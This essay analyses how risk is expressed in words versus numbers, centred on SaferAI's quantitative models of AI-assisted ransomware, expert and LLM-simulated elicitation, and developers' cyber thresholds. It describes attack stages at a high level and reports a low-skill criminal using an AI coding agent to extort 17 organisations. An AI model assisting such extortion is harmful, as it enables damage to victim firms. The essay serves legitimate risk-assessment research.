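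Most improbable events don't happen, so in most years a forecaster of unprecedented attacks would look better for having written "unlikely" than "2%". The number would protect the forecaster's reputation only in a year when an attack happened. Agencies therefore have a reason to prefer words, regardless of what their readers understand.

Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed the forecaster's recommendation more clearly than the probability, and that numbers did the reverse. "It is unlikely that the safeguard will fail" sounds like advice to rely on it, whereas "there is a 20% chance that it will fail" leaves the decision to the reader. This supports Paté-Cornell's complaint that qualitative assessments mix facts with preferences. Word choice can also affect trust in the people giving the warning. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025)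 describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which some of the climate panel's wording led people to think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were implausible.

### Risks below 1%

Most of this evidence favours giving readers numbers rather than words, especially in place of phrases like "very unlikely". Numbers do more harm to inexperienced people who have to produce them. Stories can mislead professional forecasters as well as the public, because adding detail to a description of a danger can make it seem more likely. But the experiments were about hostages, cyclones and elections, not AI, and nearly all the probabilities were far larger than those analysts discuss for an engineered pandemic.

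Words must do worse as probabilities get smaller, because a single phrase then covers risks of very different sizes. The climate panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, including annual chances of one in 200 and one in a million. For an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, the first chance means an expected loss of $50 million a year and the second means $10,000. A company might pay for a safeguard in the first case but would be foolish to in the second.

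Readers may still not be able to use the numbers. In these experiments, only the Istanbul forecasters typically gave estimates below 1%, and adding a single detail more than tripled those estimates. New examples and a different answer format shifted the college graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI much further. People whose own estimates can shift that much may not interpret "0.01%" and "0.0001%" very differently, even though the first is a hundred times the second.

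## Whether the AI misuse models have exposed disagreement or hidden it

SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cybercrime are a practical test of the defenders' main claim, that explicit numbers show where experts disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of these models, covering attacks that range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, SaferAI used an AI model to simulate the experts.

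### From 700 criminals to $104 million a year

In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copies their data, locks the originals and demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. SaferAI first estimated the damage such gangs would do without AI.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of this size, and that 40% of those both copied and locked data. They assumed that 29% of the gangs still left broke in through a software flaw, which gave about nine gangs, rounded to ten. They split an attack into nine uncertain steps, from getting in (a 60% chance) to locking the files (80%), and multiplied the chances to get a success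 rate of 6.4%. The average damage came to $815,000, including the ransoms that some victims pay.

*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year*

(Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

The AI misuse models give a source or a reason for nearly every figure, which the reactor safety study often failed to do, so an outsider can find the weak ones. For example, Murray and colleagues took the second 40% from one set of statistics, but they also list three reports in which 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involved stolen data. These reports count cases, not gangs, and may not be comparable, but replacing the 40% with 90% would give about 21 gangs and more than double the total.

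The estimate of 200 attempts a year is also open to challenge. Records of past attacks suggested that a ten-person gang has about 35 successes a year. Murray and colleagues divided this by a success rate of roughly 10% to get 350 attempts, then settled on 200 because they doubted that a gang could handle so many. But their own model has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, 35 successes would require about 550 attempts, which is more than the 500 they give as the top of their range.

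This check also shows that the two factors depend on each other. If the records fix the number of successes, a lower success rate means more attempts, so the two changes cancel out. SaferAI's simulation draws the two factors separately, so it includes combinations the records make unlikely, such as very many attempts with a very high success rate.

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with one outside figure. If every affiliate earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments counted $813 million in 2024. That is reasonably close for such a rough calculation, but the comparison tests only ransoms, which are about a fifth of the damage in the model, and doesn't test the effect of AI.

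### Fifty questions for nine experts

To estimate that effect, SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. It linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks, standard tests of what an AI model can do. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws of the kind companies pay outsiders to report.

SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. The experts supposed that criminals had an AI able to do a given task and all the easier ones, and then estimated a factor, such as the chance of breaking into a system. There were 50 questions, five for each of ten factors. For each question, the experts gave their lowest, highest and best estimates, and said how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered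 all the questions again.

SaferAI combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. On each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Because all the values in a run come from one person, a pessimist's high estimates stay together, which partly accounts for errors that move in the same direction.

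The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about the chances of success. Their estimates of quantities also moved further apart as the AI in the question became more capable. Murray and colleagues caution that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit.

The workshop turned up reasons for the differences that a single total would have hidden:

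| Factor | Why AI might raise it a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware | Ransomware makers want a deposit, and victims pay only gangs with a reputation |
| Attempts per gang | AI could do the slowest technical work | More attacks attract more attention from the police |
| Chance that the victim pays | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Company policy and professional negotiators decide the outcome |

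Evidence could help settle the disagreement in the first row, because it is about whether lack of skill keeps people out of this kind of crime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. In SaferAI's baseline, a skilled gang of ten manages about 13 successful attacks a year. One case can't establish a rate, and the criminal threatened to publish data, which is simpler than locking it as well. But the case counts against the view that AI would help only established gangs.

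The exercise located disagreements fairly precisely, but it also produced some answers that are hard to interpret. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI capability, which could mean that this expert had stopped paying attention or thought the benchmark was irrelevant.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if disagreement made them less certain. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A wide range therefore suggests an unusual estimate when it comes from the second expert, but hardly at all when it comes from the first.

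Some of the disagreement disappears again in the final step, when the simulation combines the experts' answers. Suppose four experts are sure that the damage is near $20 million and five are sure that it is near $2 billion. The combined result is a spread from $20 million to $2 billion, which looks the same as the result from nine experts who are all unsure where in that range the damage falls. A government should question the two camps in the first case and pay for research in the second. SaferAI could remove the ambiguity by printing each expert's total beside the combined one, since the simulation already works through one expert at a time.

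### A total that depends on how one reads it

The dollar totals with AI in the next table come from the simulated experts, not the nine people. SaferAI had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. The last column is for an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, which was hypothetical when SaferAI ran its risk models in October 2025.

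| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that does every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| These four multiplied | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Most common total in the simulation | | $103 million | $196 million |
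| 5th to 95th percentile in the simulation | | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $104 million estimate without AI and the $103 million estimate with it were calculated differently, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference. The first multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the second is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely values for late-2025 AI gives $258 million, two and a half times the baseline. The peak is lower because many of the ranges extend far below their most likely values. For example, the simulated experts thought the most likely chance of getting in was 66%, but allowed for anything from 18% to 93%.

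SaferAI says that uncertainty grows as AI becomes more capable. The gap between the two percentiles does grow in dollars, from about $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but the ratio between them falls from about 200 to 96. The growth in uncertainty is clearer among the human experts, who gave more and more weight to extreme losses as the AI in the question improved. One would expect this, since they have seen what current AI can do but have to imagine what more capable AI could do.

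The width of a range can also change the average in a way that no expert intended. For quantities, SaferAI fits a curve with this average:

*average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6*

If the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If somebody keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls by about a quarter, to 10, although nobody has said that there are fewer gangs. Murray and colleagues think this contributed to a strange result in two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the danger. The simulated experts had also argued that AI tools would hinder skilled criminals. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell how much of the reduction came from that argument and how much from the narrower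 ranges.

### Benchmarks and bottlenecks

Estimates of the danger rose more steeply with performance on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because the real software flaws in BountyBench are better evidence of what criminals could do, or because SaferAI picked five BountyBench tasks that covered a wider range of difficulty. For some factors, neither benchmark seems relevant. SaferAI linked ransom negotiations to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, and many experts said they couldn't reason from one to the other. Writing the model down exposes these gaps, which would help a company that wanted better estimates decide which tests to build next.

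SaferAI needed another assumption to match an actual AI to the experts' answers. The best AI it could find results for had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the AI as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. In fact, it had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. The experts were judging an AI whose successes followed the difficulty ranking more closely than the real AI's did.

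SaferAI also used the model to find the steps at which criminals most often fail. One way to measure a step's share of the difficulty is:

*share = ln(chance of the step) ÷ ln(chance of the whole attack)*

In the baseline, running a malicious program inside the firm's network has a 50% chance of success and accounts for 25% of the difficulty, more than any other step. Getting into the network accounts for 19%. This breakdown would help a small firm decide what to protect first.

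Rankings are less trustworthy when the estimates are close. SaferAI reports that without AI, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network, and that the order reverses with late-2025 AI. But its best estimates without AI already make spreading the bigger obstacle, with a 65% chance of success compared with 70% for gaining administrator rights. The reported order probably differs because the range around the 70% estimate extends down to 25%, which pulls the average below 65%. A defender who moved money from one safeguard to the other because of this ranking would be relying largely on the width of that range.

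### Who chooses how the parts fit together

A critic of SaferAI's approach doubts that experts should answer such narrow questions. The critic would describe an AI model to them in full and ask how much damage it would do in a year. Their answers could then account for effects that multiplying four factors leaves out: criminals attack more often when attacks pay well, firms spend more on security after heavy losses, and the easiest victims eventually run out. The critic's strongest objection is that experts who agree on every narrow question but would give different totals must disagree about how the factors combine. An organiser who asks only for the factors and then multiplies them hides that disagreement, using a formula that most of the experts might reject.

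Two experts could give identical answers on SaferAI's form and still disagree about the total damage. If both expect 100 attacks a year, a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success, the model gives $10 million for each of them. But if asked for the total directly, one might say $10 million and the other $40 million, because the second expects every success to attract imitators.

SaferAI's modellers answer that broad questions create false disagreements. Their experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently. If SaferAI asked for the total, one expert might picture a gang of teenagers and another a professional group with a government's protection, and readers would learn little about AI from the gap between their answers. The modellers also want to know where the danger comes from, which a total doesn't show. They rely on three studies from 1988 to 1996 for the claim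 that narrow questions produce better judgments, and they admit that these studies are old and may not apply here. They also accept that leaving out such reactions is probably the model's biggest weakness, though they doubt that experts would reliably account for these reactions in their heads.

Each side has identified a real problem with disagreement, and each problem has a partial remedy. An organiser can reduce confusion over broad questions by first describing the gang and its victims in detail. Hidden disagreement over the model's structure is harder to address, although some of SaferAI's experts accounted for the missing effects in their answers, for instance by arguing that gangs would limit their attacks to avoid the police.

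The simplest test would be to ask every expert for both a direct total and the answers that the model needs. Half could give the total before seeing the model and half afterwards, in case the first answer influences the second. SaferAI could then compare each expert's direct total with the one the model calculates from that expert's answers. If the two were usually close, the model's structure would be doing little harm. Experts whose totals were far apart could explain why, which would show what the model lacks.

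That would still not show which total was more accurate. To test accuracy, experts would have to forecast figures that become known within a year, such as ransomware losses in particular countries and industries. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would estimate each total directly, and the other half would estimate its parts. If one method came closer on 60% of questions, the test would need about 150 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SaferAI's modellers say they would like to use both methods but have lacked the time, and the money to pay the experts.

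### What agreement between AI models is worth

Simulated experts would make such tests much cheaper. On the ransomware scenario, their estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by as much as 70%. If three quantities that the model multiplies were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In some comparisons, the increase in damage that the human experts expected from AI was more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

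The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the people did. Murray and colleagues say this could be real agreement, but they suspect the five roles were too similar. That seems much more likely, since one AI model played all five. A second round of questions didn't noticeably improve the simulated experts' answers, whereas discussion usually helps human experts because they have different knowledge to share. Simulated experts are therefore poorly suited to exposing disagreement, because they leave out much of it.

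Using many AI models does not obviously solve this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

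Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models assess the risk more accurately, but Kauk doesn't think the study can show this. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so many were probably repeating an average of what people had written. Kauk warns that AI models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

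The value of 241 answers depends on how far their errors are correlated:

*equivalent number of independent answers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent judges, and even with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide less than ten would. Nobody knows the true correlation, but models trained on much of the same text, including published estimates of this very risk, probably share many errors. Kauk suggests withholding those estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. For misuse, it would be more practical to ask models about crime figures published after their training ended and see whether their errors are all in the same direction.

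The study also provides little information about misuse specifically. When asked for the most likely cause of the catastrophe, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers and malicious use in almost none.

### Defences that stand still

In SaferAI's models, criminals improve with AI but their victims' defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that criminals can get round any restrictions that developers place on their AI systems.

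The assumption about defences matters because how quickly firms repair their software affects the result about as much as anything the experts estimated. In the table, late-2025 AI raises the success rate from 6.4% to 11%. The rate would return to 6.4% if firms used AI to make repairs faster and so cut an attacker's chance of getting in from 66% to 39%. One British government source that SaferAI used suggests that 10% of devices may still have a flaw four months after a repair becomes available.

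To test the assumption, an analyst would need to know how many flaws criminals exploit and how long victims take to repair them. A count of known flaws is a poor substitute. According to figures that Murray and colleagues cite, only 206 (0.77%) of the flaws made public in 2023 had ready-made attack code. If AI helped researchers find and report twice as many flaws, the count would double even if criminals exploited no more of them than before.

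SaferAI has not tested its estimates of AI's effect against real attacks. Murray and colleagues argue in their earlier paper on the method that numbers make such a test possible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, somebody will ask why, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This works for a tenfold rise, but a rise of two and a half times would be difficult to see because the figures already vary so much from year to year. In one survey that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment more than doubled in one year and halved in the next.

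For these reasons, Murray and colleagues ask readers not to base decisions on the exact figures yet. They recommend using the figures only for comparisons, such as deciding which danger to deal with first. SaferAI defends publishing them by pointing to WASH-1400, whose method engineers kept improving for decades. The comparison is fair for ranking dangers, and SaferAI did better in one respect, because it warned against using its totals before anyone else had to. But reactor engineers could improve their estimates because operators kept recording failures of pumps and valves. Records of ransomware attacks are less complete, since gangs don't report failed attempts and victims often keep quiet about successful ones.

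### Limits in words and limits in numbers

AI developers already publish limits, called thresholds, beyond which they promise stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues collected those for cyberattacks, as they stood in 2025. Most describe what an AI model can do and depend on an adjective:

| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker |
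| Anthropic | can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google | gives "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill |
| OpenAI | can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |

Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but had set no threshold for it.

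These phrases have the same weakness as Kent's "serious possibility". If AI multiplies the damage from ransomware by two and a half, two executives could disagree about whether that is "material" and both be following the policy. Google's wording uses a mathematical term, "expected harm", without giving an amount.

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, even where the evidence is uncertain, so that developers know when they are approaching one. Like SaferAI, they propose Bayesian networks, which can combine benchmark scores, incident reports and expert judgment, and update the estimate as new evidence arrives. They use AI-assisted phishing as a worked example but do not propose a particular limit.

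Aviation has a numerical limit on risk. According to Murray and colleagues' paper on the method, American regulators require that failures which would prevent an aeroplane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. SaferAI's ransomware estimates are far too imprecise for a limit of that kind, since the top of their range is about 200 times the bottom.

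A threshold could account for the uncertainty by limiting the *chance* that damage exceeds some level. Suppose a regulator would accept at most a 15% chance that average losses in the ransomware scenario exceed $1 billion a year. If the simulated spreads in the table are roughly log-normal, that chance is about 10% with the AI of late 2025 and 19% with an AI that does every task. Only the late-2025 AI would pass, although the most common total in both simulations is under $200 million.

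A rule like this would make the choice of experts and model structure very important, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves that choice largely to developers. The same model would put more weight on enormous losses if people filled it in than if an AI model did. A developer close to the limit could therefore stay under it by using simulated experts, and the regulator would see only the estimate that met the rule unless the developer also had to publish what human specialists thought.
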